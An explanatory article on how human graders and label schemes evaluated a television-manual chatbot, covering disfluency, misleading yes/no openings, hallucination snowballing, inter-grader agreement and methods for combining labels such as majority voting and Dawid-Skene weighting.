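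### Disfluent replies

The graders' definition of "disfluent" covers improper English, misspellings and unnatural repetitions. Unnatural repetitions had their own label in the museum study. The slides don't specify whether "disfluent" also covers menu paths such as "[HOME] > Settings > Support", which are common in answers about a television. These paths aren't English sentences, but a customer holding the remote may prefer them. On a related point, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) explicitly instructs an automated grader not to count appropriate technical language against fluency merely because it is hard to understand.

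The same instructions tell the grader to ignore false or unsupported claims when judging fluency, since a wrong sentence can still read smoothly. The reply about the smell of plastic, by contrast, is clumsy but correct. Because language and content can fail independently, a single quality score would not show which of them went wrong. They also need different fixes, since a developer could have a second model polish clumsy sentences, but polishing a hallucination makes it more convincing without correcting it.

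Small language errors affect how much readers trust a text. In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (2022), 100 adults in the UK read short answers to questions about multiple sclerosis, presented as posts on a health forum, and rated how trustworthy each one was from 0 to 100. The experimenters had added zero, two or five errors that were easy to notice but didn't obscure the meaning, such as "pisitive" for "positive". Two errors lowered the rating by about 6 points and five by about 13.5, or nearly 3 points per error. Differences in content separated the most and least trusted posts by about 29 points, so five errors lowered the rating by nearly half as much as the largest difference in content.

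The experimenters asked a separate group of 30 people to explain their ratings. Nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar, and only 20% mentioned anything they already knew about the subject. People who can't check the facts seem to judge the writing instead, and the owner of a new television often can't check them. The experiment is limited as evidence about chatbots because its readers thought about posts from fellow patients and its errors were typos. Current language models seldom misspell words. Their mistakes are more likely to resemble the sentence with two main verbs, and the experiment didn't test grammatical errors.

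Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, come closer to the case of a chatbot. They asked 57 employees of a multinational company to compare AI answers with versions that a second model had rewritten to remove harmful content. In written comments and interviews, participants described answers with typos or punctuation errors as less credible and less competent. The researchers didn't vary the errors while keeping the rest of the answer the same, so this wasn't a controlled test. But participants cared most about whether an answer addressed the question, and they sometimes preferred a flawed original to a safer version that drifted off the subject. This fits the view that a non-answer is a more serious error than a disfluent reply.

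Readers who distrust a text can also come to distrust things unrelated to it. In interviews for *Trustworthiness of the electronic health record in Germany*, users took typing errors in a health app as a sign of unprofessional work. One said they would have felt less safe about the app if it had many typos, though they conceded that typos have nothing to do with data security.

The opposite mistake, trusting a hallucination because it is fluent, may be more dangerous. *Why we believe chatbots*, a review of research on trust, argues that users treat fluent text as a sign of competence and confuse how something is said with whether it is true. If so, they trust disfluent replies too little and fluent hallucinations too much. A customer may doubt the good information in the clumsy sentence about the smell, but has no such warning when reading the grammatical advice to contact customer service.

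Typos may sometimes count in a person's favor, but probably not in a chatbot's. In the chat sessions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people and AI agents talked in shared rooms, the people made about twice as many spelling errors as the agents, so clean spelling may come to look like a mark of AI. *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, on the possibility that a typo now shows that someone cared enough to write a message personally. A chatbot for a television manual has no personal effort to show, and most of the earlier studies that *Beyond Words* (2025) summarizes found that typing errors made a chatbot seem less human.

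The three graders were probably more alert to disfluency than most customers would be, because they were studying linguistics and the slides had told them to flag minor errors. Readers vary a good deal in how sensitive they are to such errors. According to research cited in the spelling experiment, recruiters who were weak spellers penalized misspelled job applications less.

### A shorter list for cleaning the training data

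Lewis and colleagues also used error labels to repair the answers from which the chatbots would learn. GPT-4o first read each question, manual section and answer, chose a label, and wrote a short explanation if the label was anything other than "good". It then skipped the good answers and used the explanations to rewrite the rest with as few changes as possible. The researchers trained four of the five customized chatbots on answers that had gone through this process.

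The list for GPT-4o had six labels: good, partial answer, answer not available, disfluent, hallucination and other. It had no "non-answer" label, so an answer that missed the point would have had to go under "partial answer" or "other". This matters less than it would in an evaluation, because nobody was going to count the labels and the rewriting step could use the explanation, which might make clear that the answer was off the subject.

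The single label for missing information, "answer not available", is more of a problem. It means that the manual doesn't contain the information needed to answer the question, which describes the question and the passage but not the chatbot's reply. A reply that correctly admits the gap and one that invents an answer both meet the definition, although the second is also a hallucination. Since GPT-4o rewrote every answer that wasn't labeled "good", an appropriate abstention could have gone to the second step with nothing to repair. An abstention that was wrong because the passage did have the answer had no obvious label. The graders' two IDK labels remove this confusion because they cover both what the passage contains and what the reply does. The confusion probably had limited effect on the training data, because most of the training questions were answerable.

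GPT-4o received the wider definition of a partial answer, which covers answers that omit important information from the manual. In the first of two worked examples in its instructions, a user asks, "Can I select Motion Lighting?" Motion Lighting is a setting that changes the brightness of the picture to save power. The sample answer is yes, the user can adjust it to reduce power consumption. This answer is labeled partial because it should have explained where to find the setting in the menus. Under the definition on the graders' slides, the same answer could pass as good, since it responds to everything the user literally asked.

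In the second example, a user asks what the Universal Guide is for and is told that it lets people search for shows, movies and music. The example marks this answer as good, though it omits two features mentioned in the passage, recommendations suited to the viewer and alerts about new drama series. Together, the two examples suggest a reasonable principle, that an omission matters if the user needs the missing information to act. Lewis and colleagues don't state this principle, so GPT-4o had to infer it from the two examples.

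The chatbot that learned from GPT-4o's corrections gave answers about 16% longer on average than the one that learned from the first author's corrections of the same material. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the automatic cleaning favored including as much of the passage as possible, even when the question didn't call for it. The instructions may have encouraged this, because the only error they illustrated was an omission, which was corrected by adding more from the manual.

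## Answers that open with a misleading yes or no

Lewis and colleagues gave their graders one example of the label "other". A shopper asks, "Is this tv hdr 10?", referring to a video format with a wider range of brightness than ordinary video. The manual section that GPT-4o picked explains how to pair the remote control with the television and doesn't mention picture formats. The chatbot replies, "No, this document does not mention HDR 10 or any other HDR format."

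The "No" can be read in two ways. If it answers the shopper's question, it means the television isn't HDR 10, and the reply is a hallucination because nothing in the passage supports that claim. If it goes with the words that follow, as if the question were whether the document mentions HDR 10, the reply is an appropriate abstention, labeled "IDK – good" on the graders' list.

Lewis and colleagues chose neither label. They say the reply correctly amounts to "I don't know", but its first word misleadingly suggests that the answer is no. On that view, "Hallucination" doesn't fit, since the reply's one full statement is true. "IDK – good" would have been too lenient, because it counts toward the study's overall score for good answers. "IDK – bad" doesn't apply, since the passage doesn't contain the answer.

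The HDR 10 reply is labeled differently because of the word "No". Without it, the reply would have the same form as the one about how far the television sticks out from the wall, which the slides label "IDK – good".

### Yes, no and silence

A passage can support a yes, support a no, or be silent. "Yes" and "No" cover only two of these cases:

| What the passage contains | Faithful reply to "Is this TV HDR 10?" |
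|---|---|
| A statement that the television supports HDR 10 | "Yes" |
| A statement that the television doesn't support HDR 10 | "No" |
| Nothing about HDR 10 | An abstention |

Answering "No" in the third case follows the closed-world assumption, under which any statement that doesn't follow from the stored facts counts as false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named this rule in the 1970s, in work on databases.

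The rule is sound when the facts are complete. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave language models a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a series of flights led from one city to another. They told the models that the list included every available flight. If no chain of listed flights links the two cities in that direction, the right answer is no, even without an explicit statement that there is no route.

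One section of a manual is not complete in this way. The section about the remote control would read the same whether or not the television could show HDR 10, so its not mentioning HDR 10 is no evidence for either answer. If a specifications page listed the supported video formats and left out HDR 10, that would be evidence that the television lacks it, since a manufacturer has good reason to list a format the television supports. The system would still have to retrieve the whole list, because a format missing from the first half might appear in the second.

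The rule can even lead to a contradiction. Suppose a manual states that a television supports either HDR 10 or another format, depending on the model. We can't tell from this which format a particular television supports, so under the rule we would deny both, although the manual guarantees one of them. The Samsung manual does cover several models, since notes in its remote-control section refer owners of QLED and UHD televisions to different instructions. A flat yes or no could therefore be right for some owners and wrong for others.

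It can be hard for graders to tell whether a passage supports a yes or doesn't address the question. Another shopper asked whether the television could play content from an iPad or iPhone, and someone on the forum answered yes. The only relevant information in the passage was that owners can install Samsung's SmartThings app from the App Store or Google Play Store. Apple devices get their apps from the App Store, so the television evidently works with them in some way, but that doesn't necessarily mean it can play their content.

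The shopper can at least see where the "No" in the HDR 10 reply comes from. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system states the same inference as fact. A user asks how much Green Fields Co. raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text has information about 2018 but nothing about fundraising, yet the system replies that the company "did not raise any funds" that month. The reference answer is "Unable to answer".

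Leung and colleagues attribute the error to the model's assumption that no fundraising occurred, and they classify it as an abstention failure, one of their sixteen error types. Under the television study's labels, it would be a hallucination. The sentence can only be read as a claim about the company, not the document. It also goes further than the question, since large-scale financing is only one way to raise funds. The claim might be true, but the answer doesn't tell the reader that it is based on missing information in the text.

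### A "Yes" without the instructions

A "yes" can also mislead by making an incomplete answer seem complete. GPT-4o's cleaning instructions label the "Yes" to "Can I select Motion Lighting?" a partial answer, even though the passage supports it. The "Yes" answers the literal question, but people who ask "Can I ...?" about a setting often want to know how, and the reply doesn't give the steps.

GPT-4o's instructions for rewriting include a corrected version that keeps the whole original sentence, including "Yes", and adds the menu path (Home, Settings, General, Eco Solution). Deleting the first word would be enough to correct the HDR 10 reply.

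Whether the Motion Lighting answer is misleading depends on who is asking. "Yes" may be enough for a shopper who is comparing models and only wants to know whether the feature exists, but the owner of the television probably needs the menu path. A grader sees the same words in both cases and has to guess which person asked.

A "Yes" can also seem to answer more than one question. In the example about the antenna and the wall mount, one reply begins "Yes, this TV has an antenna output" and then says that the passage doesn't mention the mounting holes. Lewis and colleagues accept it as "IDK – good", though a hurried shopper could take the "Yes" as the answer to both questions. They probably graded it more leniently than the HDR 10 reply because the words right after "Yes" show which question it answers.

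### Why a model may commit to its first word

Most language models write one token at a time and can't delete a token they have written. Once a model has written "No", it predicts the rest of the answer from text that includes that word, and text that begins with "No" usually goes on to explain why not.

Zhang and colleagues studied the effect in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Besides the flight questions, they asked whether numbers were prime and whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, with 500 questions of each kind. GPT-3.5 began with "Yes" or "No" in 98% of its replies and GPT-4 in 96%. Many of these openings were wrong, and the models then justified them with false claims. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime on the grounds that 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. When the researchers asked about the false claims separately,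 GPT-4 recognized 87% of them as false and GPT-3.5 recognized 67%. Zhang and colleagues use the term "snowballing" for this effect, in which an early mistake leads the model into further mistakes it would otherwise avoid.

The researchers suggest two causes. English speakers often say yes or no before they give reasons, and models learn this pattern. Some questions also take more steps to work out than a model can do before it produces the first word. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the models got every senator question right and made far fewer errors on the other two sets. The original error rates are hard to interpret, though, because all the questions in a set had the same correct answer. A model that tends to answer "No" would do badly on the prime numbers for that reason alone.

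In the HDR 10 reply, the chatbot follows "No" with a true sentence that happens to be negative, so the "No" fits grammatically. The error doesn't snowball, because the chatbot doesn't invent a reason for the "No", such as that the television supports only ordinary video. The question also needs no chain of reasoning, so something else probably made "No" a likely first word.

One possible explanation is that models tend to prefer "No" when they lack knowledge, as Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) describe in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4o and three small open models the same questions in two forms, as yes-or-no questions and as a choice between two statements. For each form, they measured how much more accurate a model was when the right answer was negative than when it was positive, with a bigger gap meaning a stronger leaning toward the negative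 answer. When the models lacked the knowledge to answer, the gap was bigger in the yes-or-no form in about 86% of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. The models therefore seem to favor the word "No" itself, as well as negative answers in general.

Many of those "No" answers apparently meant "I don't know". When Song and colleagues added the option "Unanswerable" to the yes-or-no questions, Llama-3.1-8B switched about 78% of its "No" answers to it, compared with 43% to 67% of its "Yes" answers. Most of the television chatbots used a closely related model. The comparison is imperfect because Song and colleagues sorted the questions by what the models had learned in training, while the television chatbots were given passages that lacked the answer.

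The wording of abstentions may give "No" a further advantage. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to the first token of a short answer. In one case the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model divided about half of the probability among the openings "Saint", "St" and "C". It instead chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because that token had 31%, more than any other single token. An abstention can likewise begin with "I'm", "Unfortunately", "The" or "This", while a denial nearly always begins with "No". A model could therefore be more likely to abstain than to deny and still start with "No". This is a conjecture, since Yeom and colleagues tested trivia and multiple-choice questions.

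They also found that training models to follow instructions makes them give a higher probability to the first token they choose. When a model chose a wrong first token even though the right answer had a fair share of the probability, the wrong token's probability averaged 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest. In versions without that training, it stayed near 0.30 at every size.

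If early commitment is the problem, having the model reason before it answers should help, and some tests support this. In *Thinking Out of Order* (2026), prompts that required the answer before the reasoning lowered the accuracy of ordinary language models by up to 67% in relative terms. Diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right, lost at most 4%.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 one question, whether someone who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that had the model describe the situation and the task before recommending anything, it was right in all 20 trials and in 100 more. Jo then tried the long prompt of an interview-coaching product, which contained the same steps but also told the model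 to lead with specifics. It was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly noted that the car must be at the car wash. As in the HDR 10 reply, the opening contradicts the rest. The two prompts differed in much more than answer order, so order may not explain the whole drop.

Other results show that reasoning first doesn't reliably fix the problem. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the car wash question to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of the sampled replies under every prompt, with or without long reasoning beforehand. The ten-line prompt that had worked perfectly with Claude produced the wrong answer every time. A model may settle on an answer before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could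 read the final answer from a model's internal activity before the reasoning began. They could change the answer by changing that activity, and the model sometimes made up premises to support the new one.

Giving the answer before the justification can reduce errors. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a system that had to pick the one true statement about an image. With a small model, its error score fell from 0.142 to 0.082 when the answer came first. Song and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting tended to strengthen the preference for "No".

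Training may also favor a firm opening. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guesses over admissions of uncertainty. Guessing is especially attractive on yes-or-no questions, because a random guess is right about half the time. When Lewis and colleagues had Llama answer the human-written training questions, they asked for "short and conversational" answers, and a conversational answer to a yes-or-no question usually starts with "yes" or "no".

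### Misleading openings in search summaries

Google's AI Overviews summarize retrieved web pages above search results, so similar errors there can reach far more people than those of a television chatbot. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) describes a man in Toronto who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview began, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Beneath it was a *Daily Mail* article about his death. The opening has the same effect as a misleading "no", though it doesn't use the word, and it turns a failure to find reports into a claim that none exist.

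Another user asked in what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organization's own list of 165 inductees, which includes him. If his name had been missing, it would have been reasonable to conclude that he wasn't inducted, since a hall of fame presumably lists all its members.

The clearest cases come from questions about dates. In BGR's *Google Spent Billions Building AI Just To Make Search Dumber Than Ever* (2025), a columnist asked Google whether it was 2025. The AI overview answered no and cited a Wikipedia article whose first sentence gave 2025 as the current year. According to Android Authority (2025), Google Search identified the year correctly by May 30, 2025, and Google said it was working on an update for this type of issue.

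In January 2026, Google's AI overview still began "No, 2027 is not next year", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened with the same mistake but corrected it later in the reply, while Gemini 3 answered correctly. Government Technology's *Does AI know that 1995 was 30 years ago?* describes overviews that denied that 1995 was 30 years ago, then confirmed it in the next sentence.

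A self-correcting reply, like the HDR 10 reply, misleads someone who reads only the beginning. But "No, 2027 is not next year" is a false statement that the model later withdraws, and it can't be read as a remark about a document. A grader using the television study's list could reasonably call it a hallucination.

These cases don't show how often misleading openings occur. The Star also reports a test by the startup Oumi, which ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. It found the overviews accurate 85% of the time in October and 91% in February. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't reflect what people search for. The accuracy rates also cover whole answers, so they don't separate a misleading yes or no from other mistakes.

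### What the "other" label contains

In the television study, the final label was "other" for 36 of the 350 answers to forum questions, or about 10%. It was "other" for none of the 350 answers to questions written from the manual. Each chatbot answered 50 forum questions:

| Chatbot | Forum answers labeled "other" |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 |
| Llama trained on its own questions and answers, plus 100 abstentions | 2 |
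| Llama without extra training | 5 |
| Llama trained on answers that the first author corrected | 5 |
| Llama trained on its own questions and answers | 7 |
| Llama trained on questions and answers from GPT-4o | 8 |
| Llama trained on answers that GPT-4o corrected | 9 |

The graders had to explain each "other" in a note, but Lewis and colleagues don't report the notes, so we can't tell how many of the 36 were misleading openings. The pattern does fit misleading openings. Most forum questions call for an abstention, and shoppers often ask whether a television has some feature. By contrast, nearly all of the questions written from the manual have an answer in the passage, and about half are how-to questions, for which "No" isn't a possible answer.

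The total number of misleading openings could be lower than 36, because some "other" replies may have had unrelated faults. It could also be higher, because graders who took a "No" at face value may have labeled the reply a hallucination. In addition, "other" ranked last in severity, so any other error label overrode it when all three graders disagreed.

The best clue to a remedy comes from the two chatbots trained on Llama's own questions and answers. Adding 100 abstentions to the 416 training pairs reduced "other" labels from 7 to 2, while appropriate abstentions rose by five. The published example of an added abstention, about Dynamic mode, begins "I'm sorry, I can't find any information". A chatbot that learns to open this way names what the user asked about without first choosing yes or no.

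The evidence for this is weak. If the two chatbots were equally prone to such errors, nine errors would split at least this unevenly by chance about one time in six. The published example is also a how-to question, so it doesn't show whether the training included abstentions on yes-or-no questions.

### A separate label or a shorter list

The size of the "other" category is the best argument for giving misleading openings their own label. Among the forum answers, "other" was the most common error after hallucination and about twice as common as the remaining four labels combined. A developer can't do much with a category that large and vague. With a separate label, Lewis and colleagues could have shown whether the 100 abstentions removed misleading openings or something else.

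A ninth label would also give the graders one more way to disagree, and it would apply only to replies that begin with yes, no or an equivalent. But a longer list isn't necessarily harder to use. When Higashinaka and colleagues revised their list of errors in small talk, agreement rose sharply even though the new list had one more type, because annotators could see more of the errors in the reply itself.

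Graders could check for a misleading opening just as directly by reading the first word alone, noting which answer it gives, and seeing whether the passage supports that answer. The HDR 10 reply fails this check. The Motion Lighting answer passes, which seems right because its fault is an omission, and "partial answer" already covers that.

A tick box beside the main label would probably work better than a ninth label. A reply can have a misleading opening and also contain an invented detail, and with only one label per reply, the results wouldn't show the misleading opening. With a tick box, graders could label the HDR 10 reply "IDK – good" and tick the box, and researchers could report the score with and without ticked replies. The extra work makes sense for a chatbot that gets many yes-or-no questions it can't answer. For one that gets mostly how-to questions, keeping "other" and publishing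 the graders' notes would be enough.

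## The television manual study: majority voting and results

The three linguistics students graded answers to 100 questions, 50 written from the manual and 50 from the shopping forum. All seven chatbots answered every question, so each student labeled 700 answers, working independently. Lewis and colleagues combined the labels by majority vote. If at least two students chose the same label, it became final. If all three chose different labels, the answer got the label of the most severe error, in this order:

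1. Hallucination
2. Non-answer
3. Partial answer
4. IDK – bad
5. Disfluent
6. Other

"Good" and "IDK – good" (the label for an appropriate abstention) aren't in the ranking because they aren't errors. An answer can receive one of them only if two graders choose it. In the table below, the third row is the study's own example and the rest are invented:

| Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Final label |
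|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Hallucination | Good |
| Good | Partial answer | Partial answer | Partial answer |
| Hallucination | Good | Partial answer | Hallucination |
| Good | Disfluent | IDK – bad | IDK – bad |
| Good | IDK – good | Other | Other |

In both the first and third rows, one grader marks a hallucination and the other two don't. Of these two rows, only the third gets hallucination as its final label, because the other two graders agree with each other in the first row but not in the third.

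The last row is harder to defend because it counts an answer as an error even though two graders found it acceptable, only under different labels. This could easily happen with the reply that confirms an antenna output and then states that the passage doesn't mention mounting holes. One grader might call it good, another might call it an appropriate abstention, and a third might object to the opening "Yes". Lewis and colleagues could have avoided the problem by voting first on whether an answer was acceptable and then on its label, in which case the reply would have passed by two votes to one.

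Majority voting is more lenient than the rule in the museum study, where one grader's verdict was enough to label an answer a hallucination. It also works against the instruction to flag anything "iffy", because if only one grader flags an answer, the other two can outvote that grader by agreeing with each other.

The paper reports one label per grader, but the slides allowed "one or more". If any grader entered several, someone had to choose one before the vote, a step Lewis and colleagues don't mention. That choice could change the result. Suppose the three entries are "hallucination and disfluent", "disfluent" and "good". If every label counts, "disfluent" wins with two votes. If the first entry is reduced to its more severe error, all three labels differ and "hallucination" wins.

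### How often the graders agreed

All three graders agreed on 63.14% of the answers, and exactly two agreed on 36.43%. With 700 answers, these percentages correspond to whole numbers:

| Labels | Answers | Pairs of graders who agree |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 442 | 3 of 3 |
| Two the same | 255 | 1 of 3 |
| All different | 3 | 0 of 3 |

The severity ranking therefore decided only three final labels, so its treatment of "good" and "IDK – good" can't have affected the results much. Two-to-one votes mattered far more, since they decided more than a third of the labels.

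For comparison with alpha, about 75% of the pairs of graders agreed. Each answer has three pairs of graders, so there are 2,100 pairs in all. All three pairs agreed on 442 answers and only one pair agreed on 255, which gives 442 × 3 + 255 = 1,581 agreeing pairs.

Lewis and colleagues report an alpha of 0.625. Alpha equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so their observed agreement of 0.753 implies chance agreement of about 0.34.

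The final labels offer a rough check on this figure. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, calculate chance agreement under alpha by squaring each label's share of all the labels and adding the squares. About 54% of the final labels were "good", 25% were "IDK – good" and 10% were "hallucination". With the rarer labels included, the sum is 0.37, which is close enough to 0.34 for the published figures to be consistent. It's slightly higher probably because voting removes lone labels and leaves the final ones less varied than the originals.

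The paper calls an alpha of 0.625 "substantial agreement". This matches Landis and Koch's 1977 scale for kappa, a related measure, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. But the result is below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum alpha for tentative conclusions. His 2019 advice, as summarized in ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, is to reject data below that value.

Alpha fell slightly short of 0.667. With the same chance agreement, it would have reached that level if 78% of pairs had agreed, only three percentage points more than did. Reaching 0.80 would have required 87%. A rough 95% interval for alpha is 0.59 to 0.66 if the 700 answers are independent. They probably aren't, because each question has seven answers, so the real interval is probably wider and may include 0.667. It would have been safer to call the agreement "moderate".

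Alpha for all eight labels also doesn't measure how well the graders agreed on whether an answer was acceptable, which matters most for the overall score. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* explains that merging categories raises both observed and chance agreement, so a chance-corrected measure can go up or down. If many disagreements were between "good" and "IDK – good", merging the two would remove them. If none were, merging would leave agreement at 75% of pairs but raise chance agreement to around 60%, and alpha would fall to about 0.4. Lewis and colleagues don't report which labels the graders confused, so the reliability of the overall score is unknown.

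### When a majority is right

Suppose each grader has the same probability p of choosing the right label, and their mistakes are independent. A majority chooses the right label if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). These add up to

3p² − 2p³

If each grader is right with probability 0.8, a majority of three is right with probability 0.896, so voting removes nearly half of the errors that a single grader would make. Voting makes the result worse for an error that most people miss, because each grader is then right less than half the time. If that probability is 0.4, for example, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352, and adding more graders lowers it further.

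If there were only two possible labels, p, the chance that a single grader is right, could be estimated from the agreement figures. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.753 and p ≈ 0.86. A majority of the three graders would then be right about 94% of the time. The television graders had eight labels, but all three chose different labels for only three answers, so most disputes evidently involved just two labels.

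The 94% is probably too high because graders tend to make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. If three graders with 80% accuracy made exactly the same mistakes, their majority vote would also be right 80% of the time. They would agree perfectly, so high agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. In the television study, all three graders had similar training and had read the same slides. An example on the slides that treated a doubtful answer as correct could have led all three to make the same mistake.

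Voting does at least reduce the effect of individual quirks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used the same two-out-of-three rule to combine labels from human coders. Language models generally agreed more closely with the majority label than with individual coders. We would expect this if voting cancels out some random mistakes, but it could also happen if the models shared the majority's biases.

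### Weighting graders by their accuracy

Majority voting gives careful and careless graders equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had medical records in mind, where several doctors may take different histories from the same patient.

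The method starts with guesses at the true labels, which can be the majority votes. It compares each grader's labels with these guesses to estimate how often that grader confuses one label with another. It then uses these error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example with two labels and three graders whose error rates are already known. If we call the labels "hallucination" and "good", hallucinations make up 20% of the answers, and the graders behave as follows:

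| Grader | Flags a real hallucination | Flags a good answer by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% |
| B | 65% | 30% |
| C | 90% | 20% |

A and B label an answer "hallucination", and C labels it "good". To find out which is more likely, we multiply how common each kind of answer is by the probability that it would receive these three labels:

- Hallucination: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
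- Good: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The first number is 11% of the total, so the answer is probably good even though two of the three graders flagged it. This is because A and B raise many false alarms, C rarely misses a hallucination, and hallucinations are uncommon.

This method adjusts for bias, so a grader who is consistently too strict can still be useful, but a grader whose labels are unrelated to the answers has no influence on the result.

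*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators who cast three, five or seven votes on each product. Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting. Some of the simulated annotators were adversarial, and without them the advantage was 3.0 to 3.5 points. The advantage was 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. Graders looking for a small invented detail in a fluent answer would plausibly make the same kind of mistake. But the simulated annotators made independent mistakes, as the method assumes, so the advantage would be smaller with human graders who overlook the same details.

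The method also needs plenty of data. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, used it to combine ratings from five language models. With 1,600 news summaries, the combined ratings had a correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.529 against 0.526).

The television study had 700 answers, but with eight labels, Dawid and Skene's method would have to estimate a table of 64 rates for each grader. Some rows would have almost no data. "Non-answer" was the final label for only two answers, too few to estimate how often a grader mistakes a non-answer for something else. Ahn's own method needs far fewer estimates per grader, but it assumes that ratings lie on an ordered scale, and labels such as "disfluent" and "partial answer" don't. A practical compromise would be to reduce the eight labels to "acceptable" and "error"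 and apply Dawid and Skene's method to those.

### Keeping the disagreement

Another option is to keep the probability of each label instead of choosing one. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) do this in *STABLEVAL*, after estimating graders' error rates in much the same way as Dawid and Skene. In the example with graders A, B and C, the answer would earn 0.89 of a point for being good, whereas it would earn none under a majority vote. A chatbot's score is the average over its answers.

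They argue against voting because a single grader can flip a close result. Replacing one member of a two-to-one majority with someone who sided with the minority would change the final label. In the television study, 255 labels could have changed this way, though changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out in a chatbot's total.

One of the datasets that Bonagiri and colleagues tested resembles the television study. Crowd workers judged whether the source article supported the sentences in 953 summaries and summary excerpts, with three judgments for each item. The workers were unanimous on 65.6% of the items, and 77.1% of pairs of judgments agreed, close to the television graders' 63.1% and 75.3%. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and the new method all ranked the two summarization systems in the same order, but the new method changed one system's score from 0.744 to 0.722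 and the other's from 0.485 to 0.529. The matching rankings are only weak evidence that the ranking of the seven chatbots would also stay the same, because the workers had only two labels and the two systems' scores were far apart, while some of the chatbots had nearly equal scores. The score changes suggest that differences of a few points can depend on how researchers combine the labels.

The new method isn't always better than majority voting. In a simulation with three labels per item, its scores had a larger average squared error than majority voting (0.0057 against 0.0048), while Dawid and Skene's method had the smallest (0.0036). The new method produced more stable rankings than voting on a dataset where graders were unanimous only 16.6% of the time, but less stable ones on a small dataset with two graders. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be unstable when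 there are very few graders.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, object to voting for a different reason. They argue that researchers should preserve legitimate differences of opinion, which they distinguish from mistakes such as misreading the instructions. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people compared AI responses. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases.

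This argument is weaker for a television manual. If one grader notices that the passage doesn't mention mounting holes and two overlook this, the two are wrong, and the disagreement doesn't reflect different points of view. But graders can reasonably disagree about whether a missing detail is important enough to make an answer partial, or whether an awkward phrase makes it disfluent, and majority voting treats these disagreements the same way as oversights.

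Publishing each grader's labels beside the final one would address most of these concerns with very little extra work. Xu and colleagues compare the practice to courts, which issue a single ruling by majority vote but record the dissenting opinions. With those labels, other researchers could apply their own rules or see which answers were difficult. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each chatbot response, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the responses. An automated grader matched the winning label more often when three or four people had chosen it than when only two had, so the split among them was a useful sign of difficulty.

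### Ranking errors by what the user can notice

The television study ranks errors by type. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, rank them by their effect on the user. They work on an assistant at the software company Adobe that answers marketers' questions about a product and their own data. They use three levels, of which 0 is the worst:

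| Severity | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The answer looks right but is wrong |
| 1 | The answer looks wrong, and the user can't recover |
| 2 | The answer looks wrong, but the user can recover, usually by rephrasing the question |

Both rankings put a fluent hallucination at the top, but they can disagree on other errors. A non-answer is second in the television ranking but would be at level 1 or 2 in Adobe's scheme, because a customer can usually see that it misses the question. A partial answer that leaves out one of eight steps ranks lower in the television study, but it would be at level 0 in Adobe's scheme if it looked complete and sent the customer to the wrong menu. A misleading "No" falls under "other", which is last in the television ranking, but it could also be at level 0 if the customer stops reading there.

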